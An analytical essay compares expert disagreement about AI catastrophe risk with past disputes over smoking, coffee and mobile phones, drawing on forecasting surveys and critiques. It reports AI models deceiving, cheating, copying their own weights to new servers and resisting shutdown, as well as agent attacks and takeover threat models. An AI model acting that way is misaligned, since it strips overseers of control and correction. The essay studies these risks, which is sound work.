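The Delphi study's threshold for a catastrophe was roughly a $100 billion loss, which the Forecasting Research Institute's survey counted only as a "major harm event". The institute's experts gave such an event a 62% chance of occurring at all and, if it does occur, a one-in-four chance of occurring by 2031. Together these imply a chance of roughly 15% by 2031. The Delphi panel gave a higher figure for one risk alone. Its members may have been more worried, or may have been thinking of harms to democracy and privacy, which the institute's question did not cover.

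The Delphi study warns that its figures summarize what experts believe and are not real-world frequencies, and that a small change to the scale could move a risk across the 10% line. The study can't provide a probability of extinction, because the top level of its scale begins at a million deaths.

### Definitions and dates

Some disagreements about AI arise because people use words differently. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, analyses arguments about AI risk on a popular podcast and sorts them into disputes over definitions, facts, causes and values. Disputes over definitions should be the easiest to remove, because an interviewer can give everyone the same definition and deadline.

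In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 who were sceptical, to work together on finding out what divided them. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project. The concerned group were specialists recommended by staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement, in which many people worry about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were specialists. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts, and debated online and in video calls.

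All participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The median initial estimate was 0.10% among the sceptics and 25% among the concerned participants, a 250-fold difference.

The two groups' forecasts were much closer when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of outcomes, including a major fall in population and very low well-being. The sceptics' median forecast was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Rosenberg and colleagues changed the period and the outcomes together, so it's hard to tell which change mattered more. But the groups clearly disagreed about timing. The median concerned participant expected that in 2045 AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

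The sceptics still saw some danger, and many thought their own estimates were worryingly high. A sceptic who expects trouble in 300 years will give a tiny probability for this century. Someone who saw only that answer could easily and wrongly conclude that she thinks AI is harmless.

### Expectations about progress

People who expect AI to improve quickly have more reason to worry about this century. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its 2026 panel to consider two futures: one in which progress is slow and AI is only a capable assistant by 2030, and one in which AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave a 1% chance of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 in the slow future, and 5% in the rapid one. For such a catastrophe by 2030, the median estimates were 0.08% and 1%. Optimists and pessimists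 on the panel agreed that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt.

Expectations about progress therefore matter, but a fivefold difference is too small to explain a 250-fold one. The two groups in the 2023 project nearly agreed on how likely powerful AI was to exist by 2100, defining it as AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant areas. The median sceptic put the chance at 90%, and the median concerned participant put it at 88%.

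By the end of the project, the sceptics' median chance of catastrophe was 0.12% and the concerned group's was 20%. If only powerful AI can cause the catastrophe, dividing by the chance that such AI will exist gives a rough idea of how dangerous each group thought it would be:

- for the sceptics, 0.12% ÷ 90% = about 0.13%
- for the concerned group, 20% ÷ 88% = about 23%

Nearly all of the experts' disagreement was about what would happen after powerful AI arrived. Some sceptics argued that an AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe damage, and that many tasks would still require people.

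AI Impacts' surveys also suggest that many researchers don't base their estimates of risk mainly on when they expect powerful AI. Portfolio reports that researchers in the 2022 survey gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of existing by 2059, while those in the 2023 survey gave it an even chance by 2047. The median estimate of the risk was 5% in both surveys. The two surveys did not cover exactly the same conferences, but if expected dates strongly affected people's estimates of risk, a 12-year shift should have noticeably changed the median.

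### Unfamiliarity with the arguments

Perhaps many AI researchers are unworried because they have never studied the arguments for worrying. Field tested this by asking experts how well they knew several ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals. For example, a system can't fetch coffee or cure cancer after someone switches it off, so either goal gives it a reason to stay on.

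Only 21% of the experts knew this idea well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. Field's abstract says that only 21% "had heard of" it, but his figures don't support that.

He also asked the experts to rate several statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Some statements refer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

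| Average agreement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| People overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

Academics and safety researchers differed least on whether advanced AI will try to preserve itself. They differed much more on whether people could switch it off anyway. This suggests that teaching academics about self-preservation would not be enough to make them as worried as safety researchers.

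Experts who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that people overstate the risks, but the correlation was only −0.23. Squared, that means differences in familiarity account for roughly 5% of the variation in that answer. Even this may exaggerate the effect, because the sample included up to about ten safety researchers, who knew the terms and were very worried, and a few such people can produce much of a weak correlation.

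The direction of cause is also uncertain, and Ronald Fisher's three possibilities for smoking and cancer apply here. Learning about AI safety may make people worry, people who already worry may read more about it, or something else, such as a taste for abstract argument, may lead people to do both. Most of the safety researchers in Field's sample had joined a fellowship on AI risk, which few people would do if they didn't take the subject seriously.

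Field tested the first possibility by randomly assigning each expert to read either one of three warnings about advanced technology or a news article about AI that did not mention extinction. The experts seemed slightly more worried afterwards, but the change was too small to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, or about 22 for each text, so he could easily have missed a modest effect. They also read for only five minutes, which is very different from learning a subject.

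One unconvinced reader said that a passage's author had extrapolated "naively from a graph", and another complained that there was no evidence.

The 2023 debate project is stronger evidence against unfamiliarity as the main explanation. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant, and each group could summarize the other's arguments well. By the end, the sceptics' median estimate had risen from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%, but many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments they had heard.

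These sceptics were mostly professional-quality forecasters, so ordinary AI researchers might respond differently. But if 80 hours of reading and debate barely changed the sceptics' views, a short course in AI safety is unlikely to produce a consensus.

### Different starting points

Field found that experts tended to see AI either as a tool that people will be able to control or as an agent that may act on goals of its own. Field compares this to the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt's distinction between people with an engineering approach, who start from problems in existing systems, and people with a philosophical approach, who ask what much more advanced systems would be like.

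Rosenberg and colleagues found a similar division. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which makes the rapid extinction of humanity unlikely. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals when humans, a more intelligent species, reached new continents. A person's starting point therefore determines whether they need strong evidence to believe that AI will kill everyone or to believe that it won't.

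The groups also differed in how far they trusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The sceptics were more cautious about them. If an argument for catastrophe has five steps and each has an 80% chance of being right given the ones before it, the whole argument has only a 33% chance of being right (0.8^5). But the concerned group thought that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. If there are five such things with the same odds, humanity's chance of surviving is also only 33%. The calculation can therefore support either side, depending on which outcome a person thinks will happen by default.

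One reader of the project's summary suggested that the concerned group needed longer arguments simply because it was predicting something unprecedented. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that if one fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records, it is probably not good enough. His concern is reasonable, but it assumes that people who forecast short-range questions well are also likely to judge this one well.

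Rosenberg and colleagues name four points on which the groups' expectations differed:

- how long AI will take to become far more capable than humans in every relevant area
- how often AI systems will develop goals that might lead to human extinction
- whether killing every living human would remain difficult for an advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the dangers

The participants then looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best cruxes that would be resolved by 2030 was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, the participants expected the answer to narrow the gap of 22.7 percentage points by only 1.2 points, or about 5%.

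No single answer can easily do much better. A consistent person's present estimate equals the average of the estimates she would hold after each possible answer, weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.12% and gives an event a 10% chance of happening. If it happens, her estimate can rise to at most 1.2%, because 10% of anything higher is more than 0.12%. An event could move her to 20% only if she had given it at most a 0.6% chance of happening.

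The two groups also tended to want different evidence. Learning whether researchers can reliably give AI the right goals would change the concerned group's estimates most. The sceptics would respond more to new lethal technologies or to an AI that caused harm while seeking power. Both groups would also learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds. Relying on peers may be sensible, because they notice things a person has missed, but it could also keep a whole group from correcting a shared mistake.

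*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), the peer-reviewed account of the project, appeared more than two years after the debate ended. By then the evidence had started to change. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio said that some concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", and pointed to early signs of deception and cheating.

The evidence on the question about METR was mixed at the start of 2026. Bengio and colleagues describe a laboratory study in which a model was given files presented as its own code and weights, and copied them to new servers. But they add that models could not reliably get past obstacles such as the identity checks for renting computers. The attack on Hugging Face was closer to the real-world demonstration that the sceptics had asked for.

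AI researchers' average estimate rose only slightly in AI Impacts' latest survey, but they answered it well before the events of 2026. Questioning the same 22 people again would be the best way to find out whether the new evidence has changed minds.

### Who the relevant experts are

How much experts agree depends partly on who counts as an expert. Doll and Hill were experts on whether smoking causes cancer because they had studied that question. Forecasting an AI catastrophe requires answering several questions, and no single profession is qualified to answer all of them.

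People who build AI are the best judges of what AI systems can do now, and probably of what they will soon be able to do. But most of them don't study how a technology might affect the whole world. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, reported by Portfolio, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of American adults. This may be because the experts understand the benefits better, or because people who expect benefits are more likely to go into AI.

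Safety researchers know most about how AI systems come to have goals that nobody intended, and about how to detect those goals. But they have the opposite bias, because people who worry about AI are more likely to enter the field. Terry kept the leading smoking researchers off his committee and still found ten capable people to judge their studies. A panel on AI could also use outsiders to judge the experiments on deception, but outsiders who could judge the theoretical arguments would be harder to find, because fewer people have studied them closely.

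Superforecasters have less at stake, and they have a record of judging probabilities well. But that record covers only short-range questions, and nobody has a record of forecasting a century ahead. Their recent forecasts about AI have not been especially good. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a secondary account of the institute's earlier tournament, superforecasters gave only a 9.7% chance to AI test results that occurred. The specialists in the tournament also greatly underestimated progress. These errors are a reason to doubt both groups' forecasts of AI capabilities, but they don't directly show that the groups' estimates of extinction are too low, since participants in the 2023 project did not treat most questions about near-term capabilities as strong cruxes.

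Specialists in other hazards may know things that AI experts don't. A virologist can judge better than a programmer whether a designed pathogen could kill everyone, and an engineer who studies accidents may know more about how safeguards fail. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before AI killed a tenth of humanity. People who have studied how governments responded to earlier hazards could help answer that. However, these specialists might underestimate what a very capable AI could do, because the hazards they have studied don't plan.

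One solution would be to ask each group only about the part it understands. Suppose AI builders gave a 90% chance that sufficiently capable systems will exist by 2100. Safety researchers might give a 30% chance that one of these systems would try to take control if they existed, and hazard specialists a 10% chance that such an attempt would succeed and cause a catastrophe. Multiplying these invented numbers gives 2.7% (0.9 × 0.3 × 0.1). If other safety researchers said 1% instead of 30%, the total would fall to 0.09%, and everyone could see which estimate caused the difference.

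## The argument that AI risk is in the disputed early phase of a real hazard

When experts' estimates of a danger differ 250-fold, an outsider may decide to worry less until they agree. The early-phase reading is a reply to that outsider. Step by step, the argument is:

1. Scientists disputed smoking, asbestos and other hazards before they confirmed them.
2. Experts dispute AI risk in the same way today.
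3. Part of the dispute about AI comes from people's interests and from unfamiliarity with the arguments, not from the evidence.
4. So disagreement among experts should not make anyone less concerned about AI.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who works on AI safety, comes close to making this argument in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021). He likens doubts about AI risk to climate change denial and to the tobacco companies' assurances. He writes that "the facts are not subject to a vote" and points out that most scientists were wrong about continental drift and quantum mechanics shortly before they changed their minds.

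### False alarms were disputed too

Scientists did dispute the dangers of smoking and asbestos, but people remember those disputes because the dangers turned out to be real. A suspected hazard that proves harmless has no victims to file lawsuits and gives historians little to write about. A list of famous disputes will therefore consist mostly of disputes about real hazards, even if most of the hazards scientists argue about are false alarms.

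Continental drift is also an example chosen in hindsight. Slate Star Codex's *Learning To Love Scientific Consensus* checked the first ten names on a popular list of scientists who were supposedly ridiculed by colleagues and later proved right, and found the list unimpressive. Even an accurate list would leave out everyone whose ridiculed idea was wrong.

#### Coffee

In 1981 a case-control study linked coffee to pancreatic cancer. Cuckle and Kinlen (1981), in *Coffee and cancer of the pancreas*, looked for the same link in statistics from 16 countries. Deaths from the cancer tended to rise more in countries where coffee drinking had increased about ten years earlier. The correlation was 0.61 for men and 0.68 for women. But countries where coffee drinking is rising are usually changing in many other ways.

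Later studies did not support the link between coffee and pancreatic cancer. *Pancreas cancer and coffee and tea consumption*, by Kinlen and McPherson, found no sign of it in British patients, and five of six other studies also counted against it. Their data pointed to tea instead, but they doubted that tea was a cause. Much larger cohort studies followed, including one of 309,797 British women who had never smoked, described in *Environmental Risk Factors of Pancreatic Cancer*. Combining that study with three other cohorts gave a relative risk of 1.00 for people who drank two or more cups of coffee a day.

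Coffee was also suspected of causing bladder cancer. In 1991 IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer agency, classified it as "possibly carcinogenic to humans" based on about 20 case-control studies, according to IARC's *Drinking Coffee, Mate, and Very Hot Beverages* (2018). IARC withdrew that classification in 2016. IARC's *Q&A on Monographs Volume 116* (2018) explains that many of the early studies had not adequately accounted for smoking, which causes bladder cancer and is often more common among coffee drinkers.

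An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose that coffee is harmless, that smoking triples the risk of bladder cancer, and that 50% of coffee drinkers smoke, compared with 25% of other people. The relative risk for coffee drinkers is then

(0.5 × 3 + 0.5) ÷ (0.25 × 3 + 0.75) = 1.33.

Because of confounding, coffee drinkers would get a third more bladder cancer than other people even if coffee caused none of it. Fisher suspected a confounder of this kind behind the smoking studies. He was wrong about smoking and lung cancer, where the relative risk was far too large for such a confounder to explain, but the same suspicion would have been reasonable about coffee and bladder cancer.

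IARC now calls coffee "not classifiable", which doesn't mean it is proven safe, but considers it unlikely to cause cancer of the pancreas, breast or prostate. The pancreas scare can therefore fairly be called a false alarm, while the suspected link to bladder cancer is much weaker than it was but not ruled out. Shwed and Bearman were less cautious in *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation*, which used coffee as a settled case six years before IARC changed its classification.

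#### Mobile phones

In May 2011 a panel of 31 scientists classified the radiation from mobile phones as "possibly carcinogenic". One study had found 40% more gliomas, a type of malignant brain tumour, among the heaviest users, who averaged half an hour of calls a day over ten years. But IARC (2011) said the panel could not rule out chance, bias or confounding. Within weeks, Swerdlow, Feychting and colleagues (2011), in *Mobile Phones, Brain Tumors, and the Interphone Study*, warned that flaws in the methods of the largest study so far limited what anyone could conclude from it.

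Patients' memories were one problem. In some studies, people had more tumours on the side of the head where they said they held the phone, and fewer on the other side, with no increase overall. A phone can't protect the opposite side of the head, so patients had probably misremembered which side they had held it on.

In 2024, Karipidis, Baaken and colleagues reviewed 63 articles for the World Health Organization in *The effect of exposure to radiofrequency fields on cancer risk*. The pooled relative risk of glioma for mobile phone users was 1.01, and it did not rise with years of use. They concluded with moderate certainty that phones probably don't cause brain tumours. *Trends in Malignant and Benign Brain Tumor Incidence and Mobile Phone Use* reports that rates of most brain tumours in the United States stayed stable from 2000 to 2021, while phone subscriptions grew to 361 million. Lung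 cancer deaths in England and Wales, by contrast, had risen fifteenfold in 25 years.

Some researchers still disagree. Kundi and Hutter (2026), in *Interpretation of Epidemiological Studies*, propose that phones make existing tumours grow faster instead of starting new ones. IARC's advisers have also given a new evaluation high priority. A dispute can evidently last 15 years after the first official warning without the case for a hazard becoming more convincing.

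#### How often suspected hazards turn out to be real

Nobody has a reliable figure for the share of disputed hazards that turn out to be real, but the European Environment Agency (EEA) published a useful attempt to count false alarms. Its first volume of case studies contained only hazards that governments had ignored for too long. The editors had asked industry for examples of needless precaution but received none they considered suitable. For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, collected 88 cases that critics of regulation had called false alarms.

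About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real hazards. Critics had dismissed acid rain, for example, but it had damaged mountain forests in the eastern United States. Hansen and Tickner thought the evidence was still inconclusive for another third, including mobile phones. They accepted only four cases as true "regulatory false positives": the 1976 swine flu in the United States, saccharin, food irradiation, and a corn disease.

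Hansen and Tickner's figure of four out of 88 doesn't show that scientific alarms are rarely mistaken, because they counted a case only if a government had acted against the supposed hazard. They left out the claims linking coffee to pancreatic cancer and a childhood vaccine to autism, because no regulator had acted on either. That makes sense in a study of overregulation, but an estimate of how often scientific alarms are mistaken would have to count both. The sample also leaves out hazards such as smoking that few people now call false alarms, so it can't show how often alarms in general turn out to be right or wrong.

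To see why that rate matters, suppose that scientists suspect 100 things of being dangerous, and 20 of them are. Suppose also that experts dispute 90% of the real hazards and 90% of the false alarms.

| | Real hazards | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Experts dispute it | 18 | 72 |
| Experts agree early | 2 | 8 |

Of the 90 disputed cases, 18 are real, which is 20%. A person who learns that experts dispute one of these hazards should therefore think it exactly as likely to be real as she did before. This would hold even if experts had disputed every real hazard in history, because they could have disputed the false alarms just as much.

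The result changes if real hazards and false alarms attract different amounts of dispute. If experts disputed only 60% of the real hazards, perhaps because good evidence persuades people quickly, 12 of the 84 disputed cases would be real, or about 14%. If they disputed 90% of the real hazards but only half of the false alarms, 18 of the 58 disputed cases would be real, or about 31%. Anyone making the early-phase argument therefore has to give some reason to think that the dispute about AI is like those over real hazards and unlike those over false alarms such as coffee or mobile phones.

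### Smoking in 1953 and AI in 2026

The year 1953 is a fair point of comparison, because the case-control studies were out but no cohort study had yet reported.

| | Smoking in 1953 | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm so far | Thousands of lung cancer deaths a year | No catastrophe, but some real attacks by AI agents |
| Main evidence | Comparisons of patients, and tumours in mice | Experiments on AI systems, incidents and theoretical arguments |
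| Claim in dispute | What was causing the deaths | Whether future systems will cause a catastrophe |
| Movement of opinion | Toward blaming cigarettes | Somewhat higher estimates, still far apart |

The disputes over smoking and AI both involve a product that spread quickly and researchers who warned about it early. The biggest difference is that Fisher and Doll agreed that lung cancer was killing thousands of people and disagreed about why, while AI experts disagree about whether the predicted deaths will ever happen. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) lists what AI would first have to do much better, including planning over long periods, hiding its actions and resisting attempts to shut it down.

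A defender of the analogy can answer that 1953 is the wrong year to compare with AI today. Cigarette smoking had been spreading for decades before lung cancer became common. A doctor who predicted an epidemic in 1920 would have been right but would have had few deaths to cite as evidence. If AI is at a similar stage, we should expect not to have seen a catastrophe yet.

This is a good answer, but it makes the problem of hindsight worse. Doctors in the 1920s also suspected other causes, such as road dust and poison gas. A warning about any of these would have looked about as well supported as a warning about cigarettes, and it would have been wrong. The further back we go to find a stage of the smoking story that resembles AI, the less we can learn from it about which warnings to believe.

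### Whether opinion on AI is converging

If AI is a real hazard in its early phase, opinion should gradually converge as the evidence improves, the way official opinion on smoking did in the late 1950s.

The median estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe in AI Impacts' surveys rose from 5% to 10% between 2023 and 2024, but the answers in 2024 were still widely spread. A median can rise without the estimates converging. If five researchers answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50% one year, and 0%, 2%, 10%, 20% and 60% the next, their median doubles even though their answers are further apart.

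The rise may also have causes other than new evidence. Rounding probably exaggerated it, and the group of people who publish at AI conferences changes somewhat from year to year. Public discussion of extinction had also become much more common since 2023, so some researchers may have raised their answers because a high number no longer sounded eccentric. Geoffrey Hinton told CNN in August 2026 that anyone who gives such a probability is "just making a wild guess", as Scribner reports. If he is right, the general mood could easily influence researchers' answers.

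The incidents of 2026 are a better test because they are new evidence of a kind sceptics had asked for. The Jerusalem Post reports that the public has grown much more alarmed since July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In September, researchers including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic urged policymakers to examine how companies are building AI that can improve itself.

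Most of the people who spoke up were already worried, though. Convergence would mean sceptics were changing their minds, and the best-known ones show little sign of that. Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer who now runs his own company, AMI Labs, still calls doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". People can also support closer scrutiny of self-improving AI without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is. Until someone surveys a representative group of researchers again, the reaction shows only that more people are talking about the danger, and perhaps that those who feared it have become more willing to say so.

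Even a real increase in concern would not show that AI risk is more than a false alarm. An international panel listed coffee as a possible carcinogen in 1991 and mobile phones in 2011, and the evidence against both later weakened. A stalled debate does not show that a hazard is imaginary, either. Smoking research in the 1950s looked stuck on old questions in the citation networks that Shwed and Bearman studied.

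### Who gains from warnings about AI

If the head of a cigarette company had announced in 1954 that cigarettes kill, people would have had good reason to believe him, because he would have been speaking against his own interest. The heads of several AI companies say that their products could destroy humanity. Whether they deserve the same trust depends on whether their warnings also go against their interests.

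Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that warnings of existential risk help AI companies. He is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decision-making, and he thanks the tobacco historian Robert Proctor for his help. He argues that tobacco companies protected themselves by asking for more research on present harm, while AI companies distract from present harm by talking about a much larger one in the future.

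Kayser-Bril's main evidence is what happened in 2023. In March some executives, including Elon Musk, called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed it. European politicians were negotiating the AI Act at the time and had been discussing discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information. By September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the companies' language about extinction and praising voluntary rules in the United States. A few months later, he says, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act. He thinks the warnings made present harms look small and the companies look like the only ones able to control the technology.

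This shows how the warnings could be useful to the companies, but the evidence is mostly the order of events. Much more capable chatbots had also just appeared, which could have made both executives and politicians more worried. The companies did not invent the fear. Yampolskiy quotes a panel set up in 2009 by an association of AI researchers, which had already considered the loss of human control and was sceptical. An executive who did not keep to a moratorium may have been insincere, or may have seen no point in stopping alone.

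Company staff offer some evidence that warnings about AI are sincere. In Palisade Research's interviews, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind said their fears were genuine, not marketing, and complained that the laboratories celebrate people who build models more than those who urge caution. Jacob Coxon resigned before he gave his warning. A worker who quits a well-paid job or publicly criticizes an employer has less to gain from a marketing campaign than a chief executive does.

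In September OpenAI held back a model more powerful than the one it had just released. That probably cost it money, which makes the warnings harder to dismiss as sales talk. But OpenAI and Anthropic launched other new models that month, while their chief executives were calling for the industry to slow down. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, described the companies' idea of pacing themselves as "don't speed up a lot". He thinks they exaggerate how far they need their rivals to slow down first.

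Anthropic plans to warn potential investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to The Jerusalem Post. The warning is weak evidence of what Anthropic's managers believe, because a company that sells shares to the public has legal reasons to list everything that might go wrong.

Academics who don't work for AI companies are the strongest counterexample to the marketing theory. Yoshua Bengio, a university professor, warns of a catastrophe, as do the three Nordic mathematics professors who put the risk at 60–80%. They have no product to make look powerful, but they may have other interests. Yampolskiy acknowledges that, as a safety researcher, he would benefit if his field grew.

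Lobbying could test the AI companies' motives better than timing does. The tobacco companies' internal documents were damaging because they contradicted what the companies told the public. Kayser-Bril has no comparable documents about AI. If records showed that a company warned publicly about extinction while privately asking lawmakers to drop the rules meant to prevent it, that would support his theory. Lobbying against one badly written law would be much weaker evidence, because a sincerely worried company might do the same.

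Technology companies also still use the tobacco companies' approach. Kayser-Bril notes that in an early 2026 court case over whether Meta and YouTube had designed addictive products, the companies' experts argued that the evidence was too weak to blame them. Companies may well play down harms they can be sued for now while talking freely about a disaster that nobody can sue them over yet.

All this makes it hard to argue that interests explain the *scepticism* about AI, as the early-phase argument requires. Yampolskiy says that people whose careers depend on AI will resist the idea that it is unsafe. If that were the main cause, researchers in industry should be clearly more sceptical than academics. In Field's 2025 survey, industry researchers were slightly more likely than academics to say that people overstate the risks, but slightly less likely to say that advanced AI is too far away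 to worry about or that we can always switch it off.

Unfamiliarity with the subject doesn't explain the disagreement any better. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's debate project spent a median of 80 hours on AI risk and remained unconvinced. Two years earlier, Yampolskiy had argued that an intelligent person would find it difficult to study the best literature on the subject without being convinced.

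### The charge of denialism

Yampolskiy compares scepticism about AI risk to climate change denial. He adapts a definition of the latter to define "AI risk denial" as dismissing or doubting the scientific consensus on AI risk without good reason. His irritation is understandable, since sceptics have called people like him "crypto-religious", "paranoid" and "AI weenies", among other insults he lists.

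Yampolskiy, however, reserves "denial" for people who reject the risks of existing systems. He says "skepticism" is a reasonable word for doubts about superintelligent AI, because the evidence there is "not as strong" and nobody can yet test such a system. Most of the disagreement about AI catastrophe is of this second kind. A person who doubts that future AI will kill everyone is not a denier even by his standards. He is less careful elsewhere in the paper, where he suggests education to reduce "AI risk denialism" among researchers.

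The larger problem is that scepticism counts as denial only if it rejects an expert consensus. Yampolskiy refers to a consensus in "the AI Safety community, and beyond it", but he also says that most mainstream AI researchers were sceptical, which is why the field of AI safety grew up outside universities. He answers that these are the wrong experts, since knowing how to build AI does not make a person an expert on its safety. This is partly fair, but a rule that only a field's own specialists can judge it would protect any field from outside criticism, including homeopathy. People also mostly join the safety field because they already think the danger is serious, so their agreement is weak evidence that it is.

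Sceptics also give reasons for their doubts. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues accept that a superintelligent AI could in principle cause human extinction, but consider it very unlikely because AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs. An AI that killed everyone would soon stop working, unless machines already ran the mines, factories, power stations and shipping. Each step toward such an economy would be a "checkpoint" where people could notice the danger and respond.

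They reject the usual comparison with species that humans wiped out. Less intelligent species have also caused the extinction of more intelligent ones, as when the spread of plants in the Late Devonian changed the atmosphere and contributed to a mass extinction. They also object to treating extinction as a global priority merely because it would be terrible. Governments and researchers have limited attention, which they could give to surveillance, disinformation and other harms that are already happening.

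This is disputable, because checkpoints help only if people recognize them and are willing to stop, and an AI that needs humans today might not need them once factories are automated. One of their arguments is especially weak. They suggest that most AI researchers must privately consider extinction very unlikely, because those researchers keep working and don't want governments to regulate AI like nuclear weapons. But people often fail to act on what they believe. Many doctors, for example, kept smoking after accepting that cigarettes cause cancer.

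Still, Richards and his co-authors support some research on extinction and name developments that would make the threat more credible, such as fully automated supply chains, whereas the cigarette companies refused for decades to accept any evidence of harm. One of the four, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, is a vice president at Google. Readers may want to keep that in mind when checking his claims, but they can check for themselves whether AI could run a power station without people.

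Yampolskiy's best suggestion is that juries of scientists from outside the field should judge the evidence for particular claims, since safety researchers and sceptics both have biases. This would avoid the argument about motives. Luther Terry took a similar approach when he chose his committee on smoking.

### Whether disagreement should lower concern

The early-phase argument answers the claim that AI must be safe because experts disagree, since experts have often disagreed about real hazards. But it shows only that disagreement is no reason to lower an estimate of the risk. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% for other reasons can accept the argument and keep that estimate.

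Uncertainty doesn't settle what to do, either. Yampolskiy appeals to the precautionary principle, under which people should act against a serious threat even before anyone has proved it. Hansen and Tickner also favour precaution, but one of their four false positives shows that it can do harm. The American response to swine flu in 1976 caused some deaths and drew resources away from other health risks.

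It also matters who is disagreeing. Around 1960, the people who knew the smoking research best were far more convinced of the danger than the average doctor was. Doubts are weak evidence when they come from people who haven't studied the question, but they may be stronger evidence when they survive close study.

If people who have studied the same 100 suspected hazards closely still disagree about 40% of the real ones and 80% of the false alarms, they disagree about 8 real hazards and 64 false alarms. A suspected hazard they still disagree about therefore has an 11% chance of being real, compared with 20% for the full 100. On these numbers, disagreement among well-informed people should lower concern.

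That calculation assumes that close study usually reveals which hazards are real. If the decisive evidence does not exist yet, well-informed people will disagree about real hazards as often as about false alarms, and the chance will stay at 20%. The sceptics' continued doubt after spending 80 hours on AI risk is therefore evidence against the danger only if the information available to them would have convinced them if the danger were real.

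## The argument that the disagreement shows weaker evidence

Doubt among well-informed people means little if the evidence that would convince them does not exist yet. People who hold the weak-evidence reading think this is the situation with AI, and they argue that it should affect how seriously we take the warnings:

1. Experts came to agree about smoking because they observed the harm itself, many times over.
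2. Nobody has observed an AI catastrophe, so estimates of its probability rest on theory, analogy and tests of present systems.
3. Evidence of that kind cannot bring experts together.
4. The warning about AI therefore deserves less weight than the warning about cigarettes did.

The first premise is largely true, since the case against cigarettes rested mainly on studies that counted deaths. But experts can also agree about a harm that nobody has seen. For example, scientists can estimate how often an asteroid would destroy a civilization, though nobody has observed this happen. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, describe the method in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to estimate how often large ones occur. They then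 use data from nuclear weapons tests to work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin farming worldwide.

So the third premise is too strong. Indirect evidence can lead experts to agree if they share a theory that connects what they can observe to the harm they fear, but AI researchers don't have such a theory.

### Which parts of the AI argument researchers can test

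The argument for a catastrophe through loss of control has several steps, and researchers can test part of each one.

| Step | What researchers can test now | What they can't test yet |
|---|---|---|
| AI becomes far more capable than people | How well present systems do tasks, and how fast they improve | Whether progress continues far beyond human level |
| It pursues goals its developers didn't intend | Whether present models deceive, cheat or resist shutdown | Whether a much more capable system would do so |
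| People fail to notice or stop it | Whether monitoring catches present models | Whether monitoring would catch a system that understands it better than its designers do |
| It kills or permanently overpowers humanity | How far power stations, chip factories and laboratories depend on human workers | Whether a system could get around that dependence |

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology gives two examples of the gap between the last two columns. He cites one study in which models kept up a deception 85% of the time, and another in which they advocated using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulations. Other researchers can repeat both measurements. But the deception study doesn't show when a model would start deceiving people or how society would respond. The nuclear study doesn't show how far political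 leaders would defer to an AI's advice, and its simulated world resembled the Cold War around 1960 more than the present.

Smoking researchers had a similar problem in 1953, when they had produced tumours on the backs of mice with cigarette tar and wanted to know whether smoking caused lung cancer in people. They answered the question by following smokers for years. A comparable study of AI would require building many far more capable systems and counting how many caused a catastrophe.

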